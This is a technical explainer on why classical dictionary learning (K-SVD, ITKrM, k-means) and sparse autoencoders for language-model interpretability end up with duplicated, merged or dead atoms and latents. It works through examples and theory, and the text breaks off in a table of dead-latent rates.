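# Poor local optima in sparse autoencoder training and in classical dictionary learning

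## Dictionary learning and the two ways of training it

Dictionary learning finds, from data alone, a set of directions such that each data point is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. These directions, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix called the dictionary. The few non-zero weights for a data point are its sparse code. Engineers have long used learned dictionaries to remove noise from photographs and to process sound. More recently, researchers have used them to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, mostly by training a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder.

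In practice, neither the classical algorithms nor the autoencoders guarantee the best dictionary. Both can produce one in which some atoms are unused, several point in the same direction, or one atom represents what should be two. The search may have stopped at a poor local optimum, or the objective itself may favor such a dictionary, in which case a better search would not fix the problem.

### The problem

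Write the data as a matrix $Y$ with one data point, or signal, per column. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, a recent attempt to scale the classical approach up to language models, state the task as

$$\min_{D,X}\ \|Y-DX\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d_i\|_2=1,\quad \|x_j\|_0\le k.$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors over all entries. $D$ has $m$ atoms $d_i$, usually more than the data have dimensions, and each column $x_j$ of $X$ is the code of one signal, with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The unit length removes a pointless freedom, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would change nothing. A small case with $k=1$:

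$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&3&6\\0&3&4&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&3&0&0\\0&0&5&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Here three atoms reproduce four signals without error. Take away the third atom and the last two signals need two coefficients each.

Atoms learned from real data are supposed to be meaningful. Valentin and colleagues learned 4,096 atoms from an image model's embeddings and had a captioning model describe the pictures that used each atom most. They represented a photograph of a cocker spaniel as a sum of 32 atoms. The five strongest had captions about chocolate Labradors, groups of dogs, relaxed dogs, black puppies and Scottish terriers, but none about spaniels.

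The problem is non-convex because $D$ and $X$ multiply each other. With a single signal of value 1, one atom $d$ and one coefficient $x$, the error is $(1-dx)^2$. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give zero error, but the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, gives an error of 1, and a convex function cannot rise between two minima. (The midpoint is allowed if atoms may be shorter than unit length, as in many formulations.) The problem also involves choosing each signal's support, meaning which $k$ atoms it uses. With 4,096 atoms and $k=20$, there are more than $10^{53}$ possible supports for each signal, and finding the best one is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known.

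Some of the many optima are equivalent. Reordering the atoms along with their coefficients, or flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients, leaves the product $DX$ unchanged, so the toy dictionary above has $3!\times 2^3=48$ equivalent versions. Measures of recovery therefore ignore these differences. For example, the mean correlation coefficient used in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) equals 1 whenever the codes are right up to order and scale. The ambiguity is worse without the sparsity constraint. For any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $DM$ and $M^{-1}X$ fits the data exactly as well as $D$ and $X$, so only sparsity can single out one dictionary.

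### The classical loop

The classical method improves one factor at a time while holding the other fixed. It computes a code for every signal with $D$ fixed, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced the best-known version, which updates the atoms one at a time.

Matching pursuit is a simple method for the coding step. It starts with the whole signal as the residual $r$, finds the atom that lines up best with it, records the inner product as that atom's coefficient and subtracts the atom's contribution:

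$$r\leftarrow r-\langle r,d_j\rangle\, d_j,\qquad j=\arg\max_i|\langle r,d_i\rangle|.$$

Matching pursuit repeats this until it has used $k$ atoms. The method is greedy, and it can miss an exact answer even in two dimensions. For the signal $(1,1)$, the three atoms above and $k=2$, the sum $d_1+d_2$ is exact. The signal's inner products with the atoms are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit begins with $d_3$, then adds $0.16\,d_1$ and stops with a squared error of 0.0144. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen coefficients at each step. Here it would find $1.25\,d_3+0.25\,d_1$, which is also exact.

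The trouble arises because $d_3$ lies close to both other atoms. Coherence, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, here 0.8. Valentin and colleagues quote a sufficient condition for a unique code that standard methods can find, $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, which allows only $k=1$ in the toy case. The condition is also strict at realistic sizes. Activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 atoms in that space is about 0.014. Even for an ideal dictionary, the condition therefore guarantees recovery only up to $k=36$, while Valentin and colleagues use values up to 80. Coding may well succeed beyond this limit, because the condition depends only on the worst pair of atoms, but the coding step is still an approximation.

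Another line of work replaces the count of non-zeros with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, minimise $\tfrac12\|y-Dx\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1$ for each signal $y$. This objective is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, so each half of the loop is tractable. It is not convex in both together. Mairal and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the objective has no slope. This point may be a good minimum, a poor one or a saddle.

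### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning was later applied to activations from language models. These models are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. This works as long as few features are active at once. If that is right, an activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown directions, and recovering them is a dictionary learning problem.

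Sparsity greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed to represent a given number of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a million features, with 100 active at a time, require about 920 dimensions if the decoding may be non-linear, and about 20,000 if each feature must be readable by a linear map. A typical activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, which is between these two estimates.

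Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before they settled on an autoencoder. One reason was scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. The other was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself has no means of reading. Their autoencoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(y-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat y=W_d f+b_d,$$

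where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the atoms, again of unit length, and $f$ is the code. Each hidden unit, or latent, thus has an encoder vector (a row of $W_e$) that decides when it fires and a decoder vector that says what it adds. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce the average of $\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$.

The L1 term produces sparsity, but it also makes every active latent too small. For a single latent whose atom has inner product $a$ with the input, the best coefficient under this loss is $a-\lambda/2$ rather than $a$. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the penalty with a TopK activation, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. TopK also sets the sparsity level directly through $k$, whereas the L1 version requires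 tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error.

Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced TopK in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, deriving it from sparse coding. Their encoder is the transpose of the dictionary, and its forward pass amounts to the first step of an iterative coding algorithm. They prove that this one step finds the right support if $k\mu$ is at most half the ratio of the smallest to the largest true coefficient. When the condition fails, the result can be poor. For the signal $(1,1)$ from above, with $k=2$ and zero biases, such an encoder assigns 1.4 to $d_3$ and 1 to one of the other atoms. Because it doesn't subtract the contribution of $d_3$ before computing the other coefficient, the squared error is at least 0.72, fifty times that of matching pursuit.

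An encoder with its own weights can correct for some of this overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder vectors had less similar encoder vectors, which reduces false firing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

### One encoder for every input

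K-SVD has no encoder and computes every code afresh from the current dictionary, so once an atom points in a useful direction, the next coding pass can use it. An autoencoder must learn separately when a latent should fire and what it should add to the reconstruction. A decoder vector can point exactly along a true feature while the encoder vector or the bias stops the latent from firing or makes it fire on the wrong inputs.

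Statisticians call a learned shortcut of this kind amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as an amortised solution to sparse coding. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap cannot be zero when two or more features may be active and there are more features than dimensions, even where the codes are recoverable according to compressed sensing theory. This is because the encoder's outputs before the non-linearity fill only as many dimensions as the activations have, and a simple non-linearity cannot map them all to the correct codes in the larger space. The proof covers every possible sparse code, so it shows that a gap exists but not how much it matters on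 typical data.

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault, one can keep the trained decoder, discard the encoder and compute the codes by optimisation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this on synthetic data with a known dictionary, using an iterative L1 solver called FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, because the autoencoders' atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, the same solver scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on data like the training data, with up to 10,000 features. The encoder can fail on its own, but it was not the main problem in these tests. The two faults are hard to separate completely because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes during training, so a bad encoder early on could produce a bad dictionary that changing the encoder later would not fix.

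### Four ways to end badly

A poor dictionary at the end of training can be a local minimum, where no small joint change of the parameters lowers the loss. Suppose all signals have unit length and lie along two directions 60 degrees apart, with two atoms and $k=1$. Atom A sits halfway between the directions, which leaves every signal with a squared error of 0.25. Atom B is at right angles to both directions. Turning A towards either direction raises the total error. Turning B doesn't change the error until B comes within 30 degrees of a signal, because until then A fits every signal better. A perfect dictionary would have one atom along each direction, but the local slope of the loss doesn't lead towards it.

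Training can also stall at a partial minimum, where changing only the dictionary or only the codes (or the encoder) does not help, though changing both might. The error $(1-dx)^2$ has one at $d=x=0$. While one number stays at zero, changing the other has no effect, but changing both to 0.1 lowers the error from 1 to 0.98. An alternating method stops at such a saddle point, while gradient descent slows down near it and may move away.

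In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that autoencoders have many partial minima, points where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. They assume features so sparse that they mostly appear one at a time. Every division of the true features among the latents that gives at least one latent several features has a corresponding partial minimum with positive loss, provided some encoder can produce that division. In their smallest example, the two features are the two axes of the plane. One latent fires on both and outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the other never fires, and the loss is 1 although 0 is possible. Tang and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can become trapped at such points. The theorem does not quite establish that, because gradient descent changes the encoder and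 decoder together. Even in the two-feature example, where no small joint change lowers the loss, the active latent can turn gradually towards one axis without raising the loss, and the silent latent can then represent the other.

A latent that receives no gradient need not be optimal in any way. ReLU is flat below zero, so an input that leaves a latent inactive doesn't update that latent's encoder or decoder vector. A latent that no input activates is dead, and it stays dead unless the shared bias $b_d$ happens to shift enough to reactivate it. TopK also blocks the gradient to latents outside the top $k$. Makhzani and Frey observed this early on: with small $k$, training kept reinforcing the units it had picked in the first few passes and left the others unadjusted. Atom B above would also go unadjusted.

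Finally, training may reach a global optimum that is not the desired dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Finite autoencoders have a milder version of the problem. Tang and colleagues show a synthetic case with four true features in which the loss is close to zero and the learned directions match none of them. Reviving latents or replacing atoms cannot fix this, because the loss is already as low as it can go. When the data were generated from a known dictionary, called a planted dictionary, experimenters can test for a failed search by computing the lowest training loss that the true dictionary allows. The search failed if this is below the learned dictionary's loss; otherwise, the objective does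 not favour the true dictionary over the learned one.

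## What a bad solution looks like: duplicated and merged atoms

A planted dictionary also shows exactly which atoms a failed run got wrong. Pali and Schnass (2023), in *Dictionary learning*, checked this for ITKrM (iterative thresholding and K residual means), an alternating algorithm in the same family as K-SVD. From random starting dictionaries, ITKrM usually finds 90% to 100% of the true atoms. The atoms it misses follow a very regular pattern.

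### An experiment with 48 atoms

ITKrM has a simpler coding step than matching pursuit. It computes the inner product of a signal $y$ with every atom and keeps the $k$ atoms with the largest absolute values, a procedure known as thresholding. Projecting the signal onto the span of these atoms leaves a residual $a$. To update an atom $d_j$, the algorithm adds up

$$|\langle d_j,y\rangle|\,d_j+\mathrm{sign}(\langle d_j,y\rangle)\,a$$

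over all the signals that use the atom, and rescales the sum to unit length. The first term keeps the atom where it is. The second turns it towards whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce in those signals. Residuals unrelated to the sign of the atom's coefficient cancel out over many signals, so the atom turns only if the two go together. *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) introduced ITKrM with this residual because it is more stable than some more obvious ways of removing the other atoms' contributions.

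Pali and Schnass generated signals from 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, with two atoms in each signal, and ran ITKrM from 10 random starting dictionaries. Four runs recovered only 46 of the atoms and the other six only 44, even though the algorithm was given the correct sparsity level and number of atoms.

The missing atoms came in pairs. For each pair, the learned dictionary contained one true atom twice and an even mixture of the two missing atoms. A run that recovered 46 atoms had therefore learned 45 of them once and one of them twice, and its remaining atom was the mixture. The runs that recovered 44 had two duplicates and two mixtures.

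### Why the errors persist

The learned dictionary contains the true atom $\phi_1$ twice, so $d_1=d_2=\phi_1$. In place of the true atoms $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$, it has the single merged atom $d_3=(\phi_2+\phi_3)/\sqrt2$. Its other atoms are correct. For simplicity, we assume that the true atoms are nearly orthogonal, that all non-zero coefficients are 1 or −1, and that every atom and sign is equally likely.

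A signal that contains $\phi_2$ but neither $\phi_1$ nor $\phi_3$ has an inner product of about 0.71 with the merged atom, far more than with any unrelated atom, so thresholding selects $d_3$. The projection onto $d_3$ captures only half of $\phi_2$ and leaves $(\phi_2-\phi_3)/2$ as the residual. If the coefficient is positive, the two terms of the update add up to

$$\tfrac12(\phi_2+\phi_3)+\tfrac12(\phi_2-\phi_3)=\phi_2.$$

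A negative coefficient gives the same result, because the sign in the update corrects for it. Signals that contain $\phi_3$ contribute $\phi_3$ in the same way. Since signals with $\phi_2$ and signals with $\phi_3$ are equally common, the total points along $\phi_2+\phi_3$, and the update leaves the merged atom unchanged.

If a disturbance moves $d_3$ closer to $\phi_2$ than to $\phi_3$, the next update restores the even mixture, provided that thresholding selects $d_3$ both for signals with $\phi_2$ and for signals with $\phi_3$. This is because signals with $\phi_2$ still contribute exactly $\phi_2$ to the update, and those with $\phi_3$ exactly $\phi_3$.

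The two copies of $\phi_1$ are stable for a different reason. They have the same inner product with every signal, so thresholding often selects both and leaves out another atom $\phi_j$ in the signal. The residual is then $\phi_j$ or $-\phi_j$. Its sign is unrelated to the sign of $\phi_1$, so these residuals cancel out and both copies stay where they are. The errors caused by the merged atom don't move the copies either. Most of them occur in signals that don't use the copies, and where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ appear together, their signs are again unrelated.

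The exception is a signal that contains $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ with opposite signs. It is orthogonal to the merged atom, so no learned atom represents it, and thresholding has to pick unrelated atoms. With two of 48 atoms in each signal, however, $\phi_2$ appears in one signal out of 24, while $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ appear together with opposite signs in only one out of 2,256. Such signals are too rare to pull another atom away from its place. (The repair that Pali and Schnass propose, a replacement atom learned from the residuals, works because so many residuals point along $\phi_2-\phi_3$.)

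This argument is approximate and covers an idealised case. Based on their experiments, Pali and Schnass say only that stable fixed points of this kind "seem to exist". The problem also affects algorithms other than ITKrM. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, note that one can construct starting dictionaries from which two better-known algorithms converge to a wrong local minimum. These are the method of optimal directions (MOD), which refits all the atoms at once by least squares, and online dictionary learning, whose update is close to an approximate version of K-SVD.

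These starting dictionaries look harmless because their coherence is low. If $z$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $\phi_1$, the atoms $(\phi_1+z)/\sqrt2$ and $(\phi_1-z)/\sqrt2$ are orthogonal to each other, but each has an inner product of 0.71 with $\phi_1$, and training may draw both towards it. Once that happens, the duplicates are easy to spot because the dictionary's coherence is close to 1. The merged atom is still hard to spot because it need not be close to any other learned atom.

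### When an iteration does move towards the truth

Pali and Schnass prove that one iteration of ITKrM brings the dictionary closer to the true one under conditions that exclude this pattern. In words, no two learned atoms may lie near the same true atom. More precisely, consider the table of inner products between learned atoms (rows) and true atoms (columns). For the three problem atoms above, it is

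$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

The theorem requires an ordering in which every diagonal entry is larger than all the off-diagonal ones by a factor of order $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of atoms. No such ordering exists here, because one of the copies of $\phi_1$ must be paired with $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$, and its inner product with both is zero.

The theorem also requires that the current dictionary have low coherence, that its atoms not crowd into a few directions, and that there be enough sufficiently sparse signals. When all the conditions hold, the largest distance between a true atom and its estimate shrinks by a constant factor. The diagonal condition can be dropped if every estimate is already within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{\log m}$ of its true atom. Earlier theory guaranteed convergence only within a distance of order $1/\sqrt k$.

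The theorem covers only one iteration, so the new dictionary might violate the conditions for the next one. Ruetz and Schnass rule this out for MOD and online dictionary learning, both with thresholding as the coding step. After one good iteration, the estimates are close enough that each further iteration, run on fresh signals, reduces the remaining distance by at least a quarter until the algorithm reaches its target accuracy. Their result also allows some atoms to be much more common than others, as they are in real images.

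Ruetz and Schnass guarantee convergence even when the estimated atoms start almost $\sqrt2$ away from the true ones, which is the distance between unit vectors at right angles, as long as it is clear which estimate belongs to which true atom. They think this separation condition is unlikely to be removable when there are more atoms than dimensions, and concede that a random starting dictionary will rarely satisfy it for every atom. They expect most atoms to satisfy it and converge anyway, which would fit the 44 to 46 correct atoms in the experiment, but they leave the proof to future work.

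### The same pattern in k-means

The theory is more complete for k-means clustering, which places $K$ centres to minimise the total squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. K-means is a form of dictionary learning in which each signal uses one atom with a coefficient of 1, and atoms may have any length.

*Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (Qian, Zhang and Chen, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example. The data fill three intervals of half-width $r$, centred at −2, 0 and 2. If $r<0.4$, k-means has a local minimum with centres at $-2-r/2$, $-2+r/2$ and 1. Two centres share the first cluster, and the third lies halfway between the other two clusters. For $r=0.3$, the mean squared error is 0.69, compared with 0.03 for the true centres.

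Small moves do not help. With $r=0.3$, the second centre is at −1.85 and the third at 1, so the border between their regions is at −0.425. The middle cluster begins at −0.3, so it lies entirely on the third centre's side. The second centre would have to move to −1.6 before it gained any of the cluster's points, and until then it would only fit its own points worse.

Qian and colleagues prove that, for well-separated clusters, this is essentially the only kind of spurious local minimum. Each centre lies near one true cluster, possibly with other centres, or lies near the mean of several clusters that it covers alone, or has almost no data points. Two centres cannot jointly cover three clusters at a local minimum, because moving them apart would lower the error. In an example with four clusters, the standard alternating algorithm for k-means started from two such joint arrangements and reached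 the true centres from one and a spurious minimum of the expected form from the other.

For three clusters, the theorem requires the distance between any two to be at least about 73,000 times their radius, even with the smallest constant it allows. The example on the line needs a ratio of just over 5. Some separation is necessary, though Qian and colleagues do not know how much, because they construct a local minimum of a different form for clusters that are too close.

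Duplicates and mergers come together when there are as many centres as clusters, because if two centres share a cluster, some other cluster has no centre of its own. The same holds for ITKrM with 48 learned and 48 true atoms, but the argument fails when there are spare centres. Qian and colleagues point out that with many more centres than clusters, a random start will probably put at least one centre in each cluster, so that training ends with duplicates and nearly empty centres but no mergers. One can then prune the surplus. Sparse autoencoders often have many more latents than the data have dimensions, which may partly protect them from mergers, although nobody knows how many true features a language model has.

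One can also tell the two faults apart without knowing the true clusters. According to *A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022), a centre that covers several clusters has an unusually large average distance to its own points, while centres that share a cluster are unusually close together. The analogous signs in a dictionary would be a large error on the signals that use a merged atom and a large inner product between duplicates. The analogy is limited because signals in dictionary learning combine several atoms with varying coefficients and signs. There is no comparable theorem that every stable bad dictionary consists of duplicates and mergers.

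### Merged latents in autoencoders

The theory of Tang and colleagues describes a similar fault in autoencoders, with a dead latent in place of the duplicate. They replace the full loss with one that considers each true feature on its own:

$$L=\sum_j q_j\,\big\|\phi_j-W_d\,\sigma(W_e\phi_j)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, such as ReLU or TopK, and the weight $q_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ appears alone, multiplied by its mean squared strength.

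This replacement is guaranteed to be accurate only for extremely sparse features. If each of $n$ features is active with probability $p$, the two losses differ by at most $n^2p^2C$, where $C$ is the largest possible squared error. At $p=1/n$, the limit that Tang and colleagues set, this bound equals $C$ and so guarantees nothing. Their synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so about ten are active at once and the bound is $100\,C$. The simplified loss can still illustrate what goes wrong, but the theorem does not show that this loss describes training on realistic data.

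Tang and colleagues show that the simplified loss is convex in the encoder and decoder separately, though not in both together, as long as the activation pattern stays the same. The activation pattern is the list of which features make which latents fire. While it is fixed, the activation function only passes on some inputs and blocks others, so the output is linear in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. The error $(1-dx)^2$ from the previous section has the same structure. Training changes the pattern, however, and convexity does not extend across such a change.

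The theorem on partial minima from the previous section covers every achievable division of the features in which at least one latent represents several of them. Ten orthogonal features, for example, can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and only one of these keeps all ten separate. The theorem assumes at least as many latents as features, so whenever one latent represents two features, some other latent must be dead. Tang and colleagues also use such patterns to explain feature absorption, in which one latent takes over a special case of a concept that another latent represents.

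### Testing the two-feature example

In the two-feature example from the previous section, $\phi_1=(1,0)$ and $\phi_2=(0,1)$ both have weight 1, and only the larger of the two latents may fire on each input. The live latent has encoder vector $(1,1)$ and decoder vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the dead latent's vectors are both zero, and the loss is 1.

To see how firmly this solution holds, let the live latent have any encoder vector $e$ with non-negative entries that are not both zero, and a decoder vector $d$. The loss is

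$$\|\phi_1-e_1d\|^2+\|\phi_2-e_2d\|^2=2-2\langle e,d\rangle+\|e\|^2\|d\|^2.$$

The best decoder vector is $d=e/\|e\|^2$, which gives a loss of exactly 1 for any $e$. The live latent can therefore turn from the even mixture towards $\phi_1$ without raising the loss. Halfway along, at 22.5 degrees from $\phi_1$, the errors on the two features are about 0.15 and 0.85. At the end they are 0 and 1, which leaves all of $\phi_2$ for the other latent to reconstruct.

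What happens next depends on whether that latent can respond to $\phi_2$. Suppose its encoder gives $\phi_2$ a small positive value $\delta$. At the even mixture it has no effect, because the live latent has a larger value. If the live encoder has unit length and is at an angle $\theta$ from $\phi_1$, the live latent's value on $\phi_2$ is $\sin\theta$, which falls to zero along the path. For $\delta=0.1$, the second latent takes over $\phi_2$ once the angle is below about 6 degrees. If its decoder vector is $h\phi_2$, the error on $\phi_2$ becomes $(1-\delta h)^2$. This error has a nonzero slope even at $h=0$, so gradient descent can reduce it to zero.

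If the second latent's encoder instead has negative values on both features, that latent never fires on the path. No small change can make it fire, and the first latent alone cannot bring the loss below 1, so every point on the path is a local minimum. Training gets stuck here because the second latent is dead, and the merger alone would not stop gradient descent.

Because the path is flat, gradient descent that started exactly at the even mixture would stay there. In practice, training uses random batches of data, and a batch that contains more of one feature than the other moves the latent toward that feature. Lasting differences between the features have a stronger effect. Suppose the features have weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, and we alternate between solving for the best encoder and the best decoder. For a given decoder vector, the best encoder vector is proportional to $(d_1,d_2)$. For a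 given encoder vector, the best decoder vector is proportional to $(q_1e_1,q_2e_2)$. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio $d_2/d_1$ by $q_2/q_1$. If $\phi_1$ has twice the weight of $\phi_2$, the ratio halves each round and falls by a factor of about 1,000 after ten rounds.

The theorem of Tang and colleagues therefore does not hold as stated. With unequal weights, the two-feature case has no partial minimum at which one latent represents both features, because even a strictly alternating method moves away from the mixture. The error is in how their proof handles the encoder's gradient. The proof shows only that this gradient is zero along the encoder vector, but it is generally nonzero at right angles to that vector. The exception is equal weights, which their example uses.

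The merged atom in ITKrM was more stable because a signal with $\phi_3$ contributes the whole of $\phi_3$ to the update, however small its coefficient is, so the atom returns to an even mixture. In a least-squares update, each signal counts in proportion to its coefficient, so a tilt towards one feature can persist or grow.

Tang and colleagues list the lack of a convergence guarantee for gradient-based training as a limitation of their work. Their experiments also suggest that merged atoms need not dominate the result. On the benchmark with 1,000 features, a TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents recovered every feature when $k$ was 32. Having 16 latents per feature may have helped, as spare centres do in k-means. Recovery fell to 87% when $k$ was 128. A theory that assumes only one feature is active at a time cannot explain this effect of the sparsity level.

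### Local minima from the sparsity penalty

The penalty that keeps codes sparse can create local minima of its own. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, analyse a case with a single data point and as many atoms as dimensions. The atoms have fixed directions at right angles to one another, and training can change only their lengths $w_i$ and the coefficients $z_i$. With an L1 penalty on the coefficients and a squared penalty on the lengths, each latent has its own separate loss,

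$$(a_i-w_iz_i)^2+\lambda_1|z_i|+\lambda_2w_i^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the inner product of the data point with the atom's direction.

The point $w_i=z_i=0$, where the latent is off, is always a local minimum. Near it, a small coefficient adds $\lambda_1|z_i|$ to the loss but reduces the error by only about $2a_iw_iz_i$, which is smaller because $w_i$ and $z_i$ are both small. If $a_i$ is large enough, there is a second, better minimum with the latent on. For $a_i=1$, $\lambda_1=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, the loss is 1 with the latent off and about 0.29 with it on. Since each latent can be on or off independently, some data points in $d$ dimensions have $2^d$ local minima, which is more than a million for $d=20$. Lu and colleagues prove this for a broad class of sparsity penalties.

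Lu and colleagues propose an alternative called VAEase, whose encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent. The model draws the latent's value from the corresponding normal distribution and multiplies it by one minus the standard deviation before decoding. A latent with a standard deviation of 1 therefore contributes nothing, while one with a standard deviation near 0 passes on its mean. The loss averages over the random draws and penalises latents whose distribution differs from the standard normal. In the same simplified setting, they prove that this loss has a single minimum, apart from equivalent solutions with flipped signs.

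This result does not address merged or duplicated atoms, since the atoms' directions are fixed. The extra minima also require atoms whose length can change. Bricken and colleagues kept their atoms at unit length, and with $w_i=1$ and an L1 penalty, the loss for each latent is convex and has only one minimum.

Lu and colleagues also trained VAEase on about two million activation vectors from a small language model. It had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, compared with 45.1 with 30 active latents for a TopK autoencoder and 46.2 with 38.2 for an L1 autoencoder. VAEase was clearly more efficient in this test, but fewer local minima may not be the reason, because the method also changes the penalty and lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

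## Why latents die, and what the starting point decides

In the two-feature example, gradient descent could have undone the merger if the second latent had been able to fire. Gao and colleagues found that in real autoencoders trained without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). In many autoencoders, most of the dead latents were dead before training began.

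### Why a dead latent cannot move

Let latent $i$ have encoder vector $w_i$, its own bias $b_i$ and atom $d_i$. The input to its ReLU, $z_i=\langle w_i,y-b_d\rangle+b_i$, is its pre-activation. With the L1 loss from the first section and the residual $r=y-\hat y$, the gradients for a single input are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=g_i\,\mathbf 1[z_i>0]\,(y-b_d),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=g_i\,\mathbf 1[z_i>0],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i}=-2f_i\,r,$$

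where $g_i=\lambda-2\langle d_i,r\rangle$, and $\mathbf 1[z_i>0]$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. All three gradients are zero whenever the latent is silent, however much its atom could reduce the error. For TopK, $\lambda$ is 0 and only latents in the top $k$ count as firing.

Only changes to other parameters can revive a dead latent. Moving the shared bias $b_d$ by $\Delta$ changes latent $i$'s pre-activation $z_i$ by $-\langle w_i,\Delta\rangle$, which can be enough to make it active again. In a TopK autoencoder, the pre-activations of other latents may also fall until latent $i$ is among the top $k$.

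### A constant part and a varying part

Sparse autoencoders with the same architecture and training settings can have very different death rates on different models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of 100,000 held-out inputs. They found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the rate fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since only the activations differed, they had to be the cause.

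In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions had large values that hardly changed from one input to the next. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder weight on that dimension is 0.01, the dimension contributes about 10 on every input, and the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the contribution is about −10, which the other dimensions almost never offset, so the latent almost never fires.

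More generally, let $\mu$ be the mean of the activations. If both biases start at zero, the pre-activation is

$$z_i=\langle w_i,\mu\rangle+\langle w_i,y-\mu\rangle.$$

Only the second term depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the relative size of the two terms by $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations.

### How many latents start dead

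The number of latents that start dead follows from $\gamma$. Each $w_i$ starts as a random vector of unit length. In $n$ dimensions, its inner product with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt n$. The constant part therefore has a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt n$ across latents. By the same reasoning, the varying part has a typical standard deviation of $s=\|\sigma\|/\sqrt n$.

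A latent with a constant part of $-t$ fires only on inputs whose varying part exceeds $t$. Among $N$ inputs, the expected number of these is $N\,[1-\Phi(t/s)]$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead if this number is less than one, which happens when $t>Cs$ with $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. The share of latents with a constant part below $-Cs$ is

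$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-Cs}{\|\mu\|/\sqrt n}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and to models with 4,096. The number of test inputs matters little, since $C$ rises only to 4.75 with a million inputs.

With TopK, a latent must rank among the $k$ largest of $m$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts differ so much between latents that nearly the same $k$ latents rank highest every time. The lowest of these has a constant part about $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$ standard deviations above zero. Replacing the threshold of zero with this higher bar gives

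$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k=64$ and $m=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these death rates:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero (ReLU) | Never in the top 64 (TopK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
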